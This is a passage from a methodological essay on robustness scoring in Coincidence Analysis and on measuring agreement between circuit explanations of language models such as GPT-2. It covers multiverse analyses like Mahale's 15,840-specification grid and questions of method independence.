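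Every other model in the pool is a supermodel of the true model. For instance, deleting $A \ast C$ from $A \ast B + A \ast C + B \ast C$, and then deleting $B$ from $A \ast B$, leaves $A + B \ast C$. And every other model is a submodel of the false one. Both models are therefore related to everything else in the pool, so a model with $n$ copies scores

$$(13 - n) + 2(n - 1) = 11 + n$$

The true model gets 14 points, the false one gets 15, and each tied model gets 9. The default normalisation converts these to 0.93, 1 and 0.6. Dividing by the theoretical maximum of 17 instead gives 0.82, 0.88 and 0.53.

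The overfitted model therefore ranks first, but narrowly, and the order depends entirely on how the score counts copies of the same model. If copies added no points, the true model would lead 10 to 9, and if each copy added one point, the two would tie at 12.

The false model scores this well because a complex model can gain points from every simpler version of itself. It contains every claim in the true model, along with several false ones, so each copy of the true model adds a point to its score. The true model does not include $D$, and the procedure counts that omission as agreement. Counting omissions this way is sensible when the missing detail is real, but it also means that a simple model can raise the score of a model that adds false claims.

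### The range of thresholds can change the winner

The analyst still has to choose the range of settings, even though fit-robustness is meant to make the choice of model depend less on any one setting. The table shows the results for the same sixteen cases with four ranges, using the same thresholds for both measures. The last two columns give the number of models in the pool that contain the true claim that $B$ and $C$ work together, and the number that contain the irrelevant factor $D$.

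| Thresholds | Score of true model | Score of false model | Score of $A$ alone | Models with $B \ast C$ | Models with $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9 and 0.8 | 14 | 15 | not in the pool | 13 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| 1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 (default) | 26 | 29 | 27 | 17 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| 1 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 43 of 59 | 27 of 59 |
| 0.9 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 | 28 | 24 | 26 | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

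The true model ranks first only when the analyst leaves out the strictest thresholds. With the default range, it ranks third, behind a model in which $A$ is the only cause.

The strict thresholds matter so much because they produce duplicate results. No condition in these data has a consistency between 0.9 and 1, so CNA returns the same models at a consistency threshold of 1, 0.95 or 0.9, but each setting still adds copies of them to the pool. Including all three therefore amounts to running one analysis three times and crediting the false model each time.

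An analyst who already expects errors in the data can reasonably leave out the strict thresholds. As with a minimum level of fit, though, the analyst should choose the range of thresholds before seeing the scores and report the ranking for more than one range.

$A$ alone scores well for a different reason. It is a submodel of every model in the pool, so they all add to its score. *Visualizing frscore results, part 1* describes this pattern as common. People often use CNA to learn how known causes combine, and a model that just lists one of those causes tells them nothing new, so they will probably want to ignore the simplest models even if those score highest. The post also notes that models tend to form groups with similar scores, separated by sharp drops, and suggests looking through these groups one at a time. It gives no rule for how complex a model must be to be worth considering.

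An earlier version of the software let users count only supermodels, which favours simple models, or only submodels, which favours complex ones. *frscore 0.3.1* announced the removal of this option because neither count measures robustness as Parkkinen and Baumgartner defined it. Someone who prefers complex models should argue for that preference openly.

The last two columns of the table suggest that, at least in this example, it is better to use the pool to count how many models support each claim. This keeps the false model's true parts from adding to the support for its false parts. In all four ranges, more models contain $B \ast C$ than contain $D$. With thresholds of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, every model includes $A$ and $B \ast C$ as causes, and those two claims together are exactly the true model. With the default range, however, $A$ is the only cause that every model includes, so the analyst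 would still have to decide how much support is enough for the rest.

### Tests on data with known causes

One small example can't show how often the score picks the right model. Showing that requires trials like De Souter's, which Baumgartner and Falk call inverse searches. In these trials, researchers simulate flawed data from a known causal structure and check how much of that structure the method recovers.

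Parkkinen and Baumgartner ran two extended series of these trials to assess how much fit-robustness scoring helps to find a correct model and to compare it with other ways of choosing between models.

This is the right sort of test for a criterion, but a success rate from an inverse search holds only for the kinds of structure and error the researchers simulate. If the errors are random, the trials can't show how well the score works when a mistake affects many records in the same way, such as when a hospital misunderstands one question on a form. Anyone relying on the score should look for trials with a sample size and error rate close to their own.

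### Measuring how right a model is

The trials usually use a strict definition of correctness, in which a model is correct if it is a submodel of the true structure, meaning that it makes no false causal claims. If CNA returns several tied models, researchers usually read them as "one of these is true" and count the result as correct if at least one model is correct.

Researchers measure completeness, which is how much of the true structure a model contains, because a correct model can still leave out causes. In the sixteen cases, $A$ alone is correct although it misses two causes. The false model is incorrect, but it is complete because it includes everything in $A + B \ast C$. The two halves of the fit-robustness score resemble correctness and completeness, but they compare a model with the other models because the truth is unknown. A model's score rises as a submodel if the others contain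 its claims, and as a supermodel if it contains theirs.

A strict pass or fail treats a model with one mistake like a model with ten. Arel-Bundock, in *The double bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, proposed a graded measure of how wrong a model is, namely the share of its submodels that aren't submodels of the truth. Baumgartner and Falk turn this around so that a higher score is better. Suppose the truth is

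$$A \ast (\text{not } B) + (\text{not } C) \ast D \leftrightarrow E$$

The model $A \ast B + D$ has seven submodels, including itself, and three of them ($A$, $D$ and $A + D$) are submodels of the truth, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. The model $A \ast B \ast D$ scores 2/7, or 0.29, because it also wrongly includes $B$ and wrongly combines $A$ and $D$ into a joint cause.

So far the measure behaves well, but Baumgartner and Falk show that it can penalise a model for being more informative. Their second example has this true structure:

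$$A \ast (\text{not } B) \ast D \ast F + (\text{not } A) \ast B \ast C \ast D \leftrightarrow E$$

They then consider three models that all contain one error, which is to treat $D$ as a separate third cause:

| Model | Submodels | True submodels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + C + D$ | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| $A \ast (\text{not } B) + C + D$ | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| $A \ast (\text{not } B) \ast F + C + D$ | 31 | 24 | 0.77 |

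Each model adds a true detail to the one above it but scores lower. The extra detail creates new submodels, many of which contain the old error, so the measure counts that error repeatedly. Baumgartner and Falk argue that adding a true claim in the right place should never reduce correctness. This seems hard to dispute, since otherwise a researcher could improve a model's score by deleting true claims.

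The measure also inherits the problem with chains, because it relies on the syntactic definition of a submodel. Their replacement lists every causal claim that a model makes, direct or indirect, and does the same for the true structure. Correctness is the share of the model's list that also appears in the true list, weighted by how complex the claims are. Completeness works the same way in the other direction. A standard formula from machine learning, the F-measure, combines them:

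$$F_\beta = (1 + \beta^2) \times \frac{\text{correctness} \times \text{completeness}}{\beta^2 \times \text{correctness} + \text{completeness}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, correctness and completeness count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to completeness. At $\beta = 1$, a model with a correctness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.3 scores 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6, so high correctness can't make up for low completeness.

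The fit-robustness score has a flaw similar to the one in Arel-Bundock's measure. Both use the number of related models as a proxy for the number of claims, but one claim can appear in many models.

### One data set and one algorithm

All the models in a fit-robustness analysis come from the same data and the same algorithm. Their agreement is therefore what Woodward calls inferential robustness, and it can't show that the data are right or that CNA is a suitable method for them. Every analysis includes the wrong record among the sixteen cases, however many thresholds the analyst tries.

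The analyst can learn more here by setting both thresholds to 1 and repeating the analysis sixteen times, leaving out a different case each time. The irrelevant factor $D$ disappears from the result only when they leave out one of the two cases with $A$ but neither $B$ nor $C$. The whole argument for $D$ therefore rests on those two records, which the analyst can go back and check.

This test won't always find the problem. If the same mistake occurs in two identical cases, leaving out one of them changes nothing. A second method may not help either. With both methods at strict thresholds, standard QCA also returns the false model for these data, so their agreement isn't independent support. New data from another source would be a better check, because the same recording error is unlikely to appear in both sources unless they share a bad procedure.

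The analyst could also vary the measures, replacing consistency and coverage with the alternatives that De Souter and Baumgartner propose. A claim that holds under both sets of measures has passed a harder test than one that holds when a threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.8, although all the measures would still use the same records.

### What carries over to circuits

The general procedure is easy to apply to circuits. An analyst can search for a circuit at many settings and see which claims the results share. The settings can include the prompts, the ablation method, the measure of success and the threshold for keeping a connection. Varying all of these is a harder test than varying only CNA's thresholds, because changing the prompts also changes the data.

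The idea of a causal submodel also helps compare explanations that differ in detail. If one analyst reports that an attention head affects the output, and another reports that it does so through an MLP in a later layer, the two agree. Comparing their lists of connections would suggest a conflict, just as the old syntactic test rejected a model that left out an intermediate step.

Counting submodels is less useful when a search gives each connection a fixed importance score and keeps those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold only adds connections, so among circuits with 100, 200, 300 and 400 connections, each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Each is therefore related to the other three, and they all get the same fit-robustness score, which doesn't help the analyst choose between them. CNA avoids this because it removes redundant factors separately at each setting, which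 can produce models that conflict.

When circuits come from different methods, the test can instead be too strict. Two circuits of 1,000 connections would fail it if each had just one connection the other lacked, because neither would contain the other. The two sets that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2, which barely overlap, would also fail. Because the test doesn't distinguish between these cases, large circuits need a graded measure, perhaps one that compares individual claims as Baumgartner and Falk do.

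Omitting a factor from a CNA model implies nothing about whether the factor matters, but omission can also mean something different for circuits, because researchers usually claim that a circuit can perform the task alone. If one researcher proposes a circuit of 100 connections and another proposes a circuit of 200 that includes them, they may disagree about whether the other 100 are needed. Before counting nested circuits as agreement, an analyst has to find out whether each circuit is meant to be all or only part of the mechanism.

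One could also build a configurational model of a network directly. For example, a researcher could switch four groups of attention heads in GPT-2 on and off in all sixteen combinations and record whether the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one. Each run would be one row of a table like the one for the sixteen cases. This approach suits networks with backup components because CNA can treat a component and its backup as alternative causes.

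Analysts of networks can run every combination they need, whereas social scientists have to work with the combinations that have occurred. But the number of runs doubles with each extra group. Testing ten groups takes 1,024 runs, and treating all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit separately would take about 67 million. The analyst would also have to choose another threshold to turn a continuous preference for one name over another into a yes or no.

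Errors would also arise differently, from the ablation itself rather than from careless recording. If an ablation produced a misleading row, repeating the run would reproduce the wrong entry exactly, and changing CNA's thresholds wouldn't remove it. The analyst would have to ablate the heads in a different way and see whether the entry changes.

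## Measuring agreement between explanations of a neural network

Two analysts can study the same network with the same software and still choose different prompts, ablations and thresholds. Psychologists and social scientists address this problem with multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every defensible combination of analytic choices and reports how much the result varies. Each complete combination is called a specification.

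In other fields, independent teams have analysed the same data, made different but defensible choices, and reached different results. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, point to examples in psychology, neuroscience and sociology. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently redid one analysis from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance.

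For circuits, a multiverse analysis has five steps:

1. Fix the question, including the model, the behaviour and what the circuit is supposed to explain.
2. List the defensible specifications before seeing any results.
3. Put the resulting explanations into a form that allows comparison.
4. Measure how much they agree.
5. Decide whether that is enough, using a rule chosen in advance.

### Fixing the question

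The ablation method partly determines what question analysts are asking, though they often treat it as a technical detail. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network built from a known program. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections is used only for each character's position, which doesn't depend on the text. An analyst who replaces that connection's activation with one from another text will see no change and exclude the connection from the circuit, but an analyst who sets the activation to zero will remove the position information and so include the connection.

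An earlier study graded three automatic search methods on this network and a similar one, using an answer key that listed the connections needed under zero ablation, although the methods relied on replacement. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on replacement and made all three methods work on connections, every method got a perfect score.

The naming task has the same ambiguity. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. Average ablation over similar sentences preserves that tendency, so the circuit only has to include whatever selects the right name. Two analysts who choose different ablation methods can get different circuits without contradicting each other.

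The scores also depend on how they are measured. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for their circuit using one combination of choices, but other combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, which matches the original hypothesis better than ablating whole heads, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

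A circuit's score also depends on whether results are averaged before or after the circuit is compared with the full model. Suppose the full model's output favours the right name by 4 on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit's output favours it by 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs average 2.05, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100 per cent. Scoring each sentence separately gives 90 and 500 per cent, which average 295 per cent.

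Miller and colleagues worried about such extreme scores, which reached tens of thousands of per cent on some sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of them are harmless. They found the worst scores on sentences where the full model barely preferred the right answer, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model on those sentences tended to be small, like the 0.4 in the example above.

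*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) states that all specifications in a multiverse must concern the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Circuit analysts should therefore group ablation methods by the question each is used to answer and measure agreement within each group.

Agreement between circuits also depends on the prompts used to find them. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since nobody can list all the ways of phrasing it. The overlap alone is not enough to support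 that conclusion, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different-looking circuits that worked alike. Still, an analyst who mixes templates may be averaging over two real circuits, and should measure agreement within each template first.

### Agreement on the same case, disagreement on different ones

Schuster and Boge give formal criteria for agreement between explanations. They had in mind methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, but they intend the criteria to apply to any method of explaining a network.

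Let $z$ be a case, meaning an input together with the network's output. One method explains it with $X(z)$ and another with $\hat{X}(z)$. The methods agree on the case if

$$d\big(X(z),\ \varphi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\varphi$ translates the second explanation into the same form as the first, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance that still counts as agreement. If the first explanation lists attention heads and the second lists connections, $\varphi$ might convert the connections into the heads they join.

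Schuster and Boge add a second condition, because two methods might agree whatever the network is doing. For cases $z_i$ and $z_j$,

$$\text{if } d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma, \text{ then } d\big(X(z_i),\ \varphi(\hat{X}(z_j))\big) > \epsilon$$

If two cases differ by more than $\gamma$, as measured by $d'$, then one method's explanation of the first should differ from the other method's explanation of the second, as measured by $d$. Two different cases can sometimes have the same explanation, so a weaker version only requires such matches to be rare.

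Suppose two methods search for circuits in GPT-2, once for the naming task and once for a task in which the model must complete a date with a later year. The numbers are invented, and a distance below 0.5 counts as agreement.

| Circuits compared | Share of connections in common | Distance | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 on names, method 2 on names | 70% | 0.30 | below 0.5 |
| Method 1 on names, method 2 on dates | 65% | 0.35 | above 0.5 |

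The methods easily meet the first condition but fail the second. Most of the connections they agree on for names also appear in the circuit for dates, so both methods may select these connections for any task.

Something like this happened when Wu and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained to use few connections, in the hope that they would have one circuit per task. As the number of connections in use fell, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount. Without the comparison between tasks, the increased overlap within each task would have looked like evidence that the task had come to rely on a single circuit.

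Before anyone compares methods with each other, Schuster and Boge want each method to pass a similar test alone:

$$\text{if } d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon_1, \text{ then } d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta_1$$
$$\text{if } d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon_2, \text{ then } d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) > \delta_2$$

An explanation method has to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. A method that fails the first condition reacts to noise, and one that fails the second may not be responding to the network at all. Both conditions also apply to pairs of networks. Some heat-map methods fail the second condition for networks because they produce much the same picture for a trained network and an untrained one.

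The criteria set no limits on the tolerances, so an analyst can make them loose enough for almost anything to pass. Schuster and Boge also report no experiments of their own. They note that, according to existing studies, methods that fail the criteria deserve less trust, but nobody has measured how much passing them raises the chance that an explanation is correct.

### Three measures of agreement

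The usual distance between two circuits comes from the Jaccard index, or edge overlap. It is the number of connections that both circuits contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The distance is then $1 - J$. For Chen and colleagues' two circuits in GPT-2, $J$ is about 4 per cent.

Overlap is low when two circuits differ greatly in size, even if they don't conflict. If a circuit with 10 connections lies entirely inside one with 1,000, their overlap is 1 per cent, although the smaller circuit may be a summary of the larger. Analysts should therefore compare circuits of similar size, or report what share of the smaller one lies inside the larger.

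Overlap also treats every connection as equally important. An alternative is to translate each circuit into a short claim, such as "mainly late layers", and count how often the claims match. Let $N$ be the number of specifications and $n_c$ the number that lead to claim $c$. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

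The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten specifications lead to three claims, five to the first, three to the second and two to the third. Then

$$F = 1 - \frac{5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{10 \times 9} = 1 - \frac{28}{90} \approx 0.69 \qquad\qquad \pi^* = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

Reporting the flip rate alongside the modal share helps because the modal share ignores how the remaining specifications divide. The modal share would still be 0.5 whether the other five all led to one rival claim or to five different claims, but the flip rate would fall to 0.56 in the first case and rise to 0.78 in the second. An analyst who finds a single rival claim, rather than scattered disagreement, should look for an experiment that separates the two claims.

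Like any measure of agreement, both favour vague claims over detailed ones.

### How much circuits change with the sentences

The same method can find a different circuit when it is run on a new batch of sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a statistical estimation problem. A connection has an average importance over all sentences of a given kind, which a study can only estimate from a sample.

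They first measured how much each connection's importance in GPT-2 small varied between sentences. When they patched the connections one at a time, which measures the effect on each sentence exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the average. Most studies use a faster method called edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from the network's gradients (how steeply the output responds to small changes in each activation). With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

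The team then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a newer model with about a billion parameters. They used three tasks and changed the sentences in three ways. The circuit error is the share of sentences on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 0.44 |
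| New sets of sentences | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Resampling the same sentences changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the sentences did, which is odd if phrasing determines which circuit the model uses, as Wu and colleagues claim. The paraphrases may have been too mild to make the model switch circuits. The averages also cover different tasks, since the team didn't paraphrase the verb task.

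Changing the method had a larger effect. For the instruction-trained version of Llama, the team compared the circuits found under seven search settings with the most central of those circuits. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on the date task and 0.071 on the naming task.

The seven circuits for the naming task had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of the sentences, so their low overlap doesn't show that the model has several good explanations. The date circuits are better evidence, because six of the seven had errors of about 20 per cent and still overlapped little.

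Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from underdetermination. A circuit can change from sample to sample because the estimate is noisy, which a bigger sample or a better method might fix. If several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, more data will not help. Work by Wu and colleagues suggests that at least some of the instability is noise. Their search method follows how each activation changes as the input moves gradually from one sentence to another, whereas the standard method treats the change as steady. On repeated samples of 1,000 sentences, its circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and the two methods' circuits fitted about equally well.

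Méloux and colleagues recommend redrawing the sentences at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. This test is a reasonable way to apply Schuster and Boge's requirement that a method should first produce consistent results, and the average of 0.56 suggests that many published circuits would fail it.

### A grid of 15,840 specifications

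Mahale (August 2026) ran the largest test of agreement so far described here, on the naming task in GPT-2 small. He took every option from a published implementation, and he fixed the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before the main run. The grid crossed these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Rule for scoring connections during the search | 6 |
| Ablation method, with the sentences that supply replacement activations | 22 |
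| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 15,840 specifications. A seventh scoring rule would have brought the total to 18,480, but a software error made it crash every time, and Mahale left the rule out rather than fix the error. Of the 15,840 specifications, 8,279 produced no circuit because none met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

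A fixed program translated every circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. At the main level of detail, the statement gives the layers in which the circuit is concentrated and how widely it spreads through the network. All nine possible combinations occurred:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
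| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

The flip rate was 73.2 per cent, out of a maximum of about 89 per cent for nine claims. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers, with a share of 41.1 per cent, and the second most common was a sparse circuit in the late layers, with 28.5 per cent. These two claims contradict each other about where one model performs one task.

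The circuits themselves had a median overlap of 4 per cent, and only 1 per cent of pairs had an overlap above 80 per cent. The median exaggerates the disagreement, though, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47 per cent of the pairs couldn't have overlapped by more than 4 per cent even if the smaller circuit had been wholly inside the larger one.

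### What drives the disagreement

One might hope that a regulator could solve the problem by standardising a single choice. Mahale calculated the flip rate among specifications that share each choice:

| Held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Sentences that supply replacement activations | 70.9% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 70.7% |
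| Scoring rule | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Of the choices an analyst makes directly, the metric matters most, but most of the disagreement remains even when the metric is held constant. Holding the ablation method constant barely reduces the disagreement, so it can't be mainly due to different ablation methods measuring different things.

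Circuit size matters far more than any of them. It results from the threshold and the other choices together, so it isn't itself a setting in the grid. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, and the counts in Mahale's tables imply that it was the most common one, a distributed circuit in the early layers. These circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications that led to that claim. Much of the apparent disagreement about early and late layers is therefore a difference between very large circuits and small ones, and a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one concentrated in the early layers.

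The remaining 27 per cent is also an average over very different circuit sizes. Among circuits with 10 connections, 45 per cent of pairs disagree, while among those with 10,000, none do. These two sizes make up almost nine-tenths of the same-size pairs. At the sizes from 20 to 2,000 connections, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagree.

The best evidence of real disagreement comes from circuits of intermediate size, because the smallest and largest are not very informative. Accuracy ranged from 51 per cent to 95 per cent across the sizes, and the smallest circuits were presumably at the bottom of that range, close to chance. A third of the surviving specifications produced circuits with only 10 connections, and an analyst who required a minimum fit would probably have discarded most of them. The largest circuits agree perfectly, but so do random sets of connections of that size, because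 any such set touches all 156 heads and MLPs and can produce only one claim. The agreement therefore fails Schuster and Boge's second condition, that methods should disagree when the cases differ.

### Comparison with random circuits

Mahale also drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and translated them into claims. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent against 42.3 per cent for the random ones. Pooling all the sizes reversed the order, with 73.2 per cent for discovered circuits and 67.7 per cent for random ones, because the large random circuits always led to the same claim.

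The search methods disagree less than expected by chance, so they do find something in the network, but they still disagree too much for an auditor to rely on any one result. The reversal shows that pooling specifications can mislead when they produce explanations of different sizes.

### Do the circuits behave alike?

Differences between the claims would matter less if the circuits were all versions of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found on another task. Mahale checked whether the circuits get the same sentences right. Two circuits picked at random were either both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of sentences.

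That sounds like moderate agreement, but much of it could be luck. If two circuits are each right on 70 per cent of sentences and have nothing else in common, they will both be right on 49 per cent and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they will agree on 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

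Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable. This is fair as a claim about behaviour, since two copies of one program should fail on the same sentences. The different failures are weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ, because the two circuits might contain the same mechanism and the ablations might have disturbed it in different ways. Patching the same internal value in both circuits and comparing the results would test this more directly.

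### When is agreement enough?

Mahale proposes an acceptance rule that a regulator could use. If the regulator will tolerate a share $\alpha$ of dissenting specifications, a claim is acceptable when

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

With tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the modal share must reach 95, 90 and 80 per cent respectively. The main claim has a modal share of 41.1 per cent, so it fails at all three tolerances. The vaguest statement he tried, meant for a person affected by a decision, was a two-way claim about which part of the input matters. It also fails at all three, with a modal share of 72.9 per cent.

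The rule requires the company to list its specifications with a published source for each option, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the share of specifications that produced nothing. The regulator doesn't have to know which analytic choice is right.

A company could get a high modal share under this rule by listing a narrow set of nearly identical specifications, unless someone else reviews the list. A vague claim also passes more easily than a precise one, so the regulator would have to specify how detailed the claim must be. The rule seems useful as a minimum requirement, but a claim that passes it could still be wrong.

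### How far the result can be trusted

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, Mahale. He also develops a software tool for auditing circuits, which he has presented as a way to meet the AI Act's requirements, so he has some interest in showing that current evidence falls short. But he wrote abstracts for both possible outcomes before the main run, published the code, and reported several results that weaken his headline figure.

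Mahale's August 2026 preprint covers one small model and one task. He planned a second run on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and committed in advance to what would count as a failed replication, but he had not done that run when he released the preprint. The present data don't show whether larger models would have a higher or lower flip rate.

Of the specifications, 52.3 per cent produced no circuit, and the losses were very uneven across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, lost 78 per cent. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving specifications, compared with 25 per cent in the original design. The modal share would probably be different if the metrics were equally represented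 among the surviving specifications.

All the options also had to exist in the software library that Miller and colleagues released. Mahale argues that including more of the ablation methods in the literature would only increase the disagreement. That is likely but not certain, since many new specifications could support the leading claim.

### Which specifications belong in the grid

A more basic objection is that large grids of specifications create spurious disagreement. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg raised this objection in 2025 to a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who had concluded that many findings in political science aren't robust. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverse results, reports that the study covered 3.6 billion specifications. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a summary from her research group, Auspurg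 reanalysed the study and argued that including unjustified specifications can vastly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings. *IPMAN* reports that the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified specifications were filtered out.

This could happen with circuits. Suppose eight sound specifications all lead to claim A, so the modal share is 100 per cent. Now suppose we add twelve that use an ablation known to disrupt the network, and their claims are split evenly among A, B, C and D. The modal share falls to 55 per cent (11 of 20), even though the network hasn't changed and the eight sound specifications still agree.

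Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) respond in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers disagree about which specifications are justified. They argue that Auspurg's preferred statistical model can itself increase bias, and that different measures of democracy can lead to different findings about its causes. They add that even in her restricted set of specifications, more than 65 per cent of the estimates linking union membership to social spending were statistically insignificant. An analyst who first removes every choice that seems unreasonable may also remove the disagreement that the exercise was meant to reveal.

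Both sides have a point, and an analyst studying circuits can mostly satisfy both. Before the run, the analyst can justify every option and every combination of options. Mahale's requirement of a published source is only part of such a justification, because a published method can be poor, and two methods that make sense separately may not make sense together. The analyst can then remove specifications that answer a different question and circuits that fall below a minimum level of fit, and report the agreement in both the full grid and the restricted one. If the two figures are close, the dispute over what is justified does not affect the conclusion. If they differ, readers can see which exclusion was responsible and judge the reason given for it.

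Counting specifications can also mislead because they aren't independent. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* doesn't assume that a result's frequency in a grid can be read directly as a probability. In the earlier example of ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2, suppose the five that support the leading claim are one method run with five random seeds that make no difference. Counting them as one specification changes the split to 1, 3 and 2, which puts the second claim in the lead.

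Measured disagreement can depend heavily on which settings a grid includes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) measured how often equally acceptable models disagree about what a cell will develop into. Models from 24 settings of one algorithm disagreed on 3.8 per cent of cells, while models from 24 settings spread over two algorithms disagreed on 17.3 per cent. Removing any one setting from the one-algorithm grid changed its figure by at most half a percentage point, so an analyst who ran only that check would have thought the low figure was reliable.

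An analyst of circuits should therefore group related specifications, measure agreement within each group, and then compare the groups, giving each equal weight. Mahale's six scoring rules are closely related, so by this standard they provide fewer than six separate assessments.

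## Checking whether the methods are independent

Mahale's six scoring rules all use the network's gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Anything that makes the gradients misleading could affect all six, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the network. An analyst therefore has to find out what the methods have in common before relying on their agreement.

### Two definitions of independence

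The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use the standard definition, conditional independence, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Let $C$ be a claim, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be positive results from two methods. The methods are conditionally independent if

$$P(R_1 \text{ and } R_2 \mid C) = P(R_1 \mid C) \times P(R_2 \mid C)$$

and the same equation holds when $C$ is false. Independent methods can still agree most of the time. Two good thermometers usually agree because both respond to the temperature, and they violate the condition only if their errors go together, for instance because both hang in the sun.

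Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which two independent instruments do not provide better evidence than one instrument used twice. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and gives positive results at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time.

| Two positive results from | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio |
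|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument, used twice | $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.232$ | $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$ | 7.3 |
| Two separate instruments | $(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2)^2 = 0.130$ | $(0.8 \times 0.2)^2 = 0.026$ | 5.1 |

The single instrument provides stronger evidence because an unreliable one would rarely give two positive results in a row, so getting two suggests that the instrument is reliable. If unreliable instruments gave positive results half the time, the two separate instruments would provide stronger evidence, by 2.25 to 2.

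This exception rarely helps with neural networks. It applies only if an unreliable method gives a new random answer on each run, but a flawed patching experiment gives the same wrong answer every time the analyst runs it on the same sentences.

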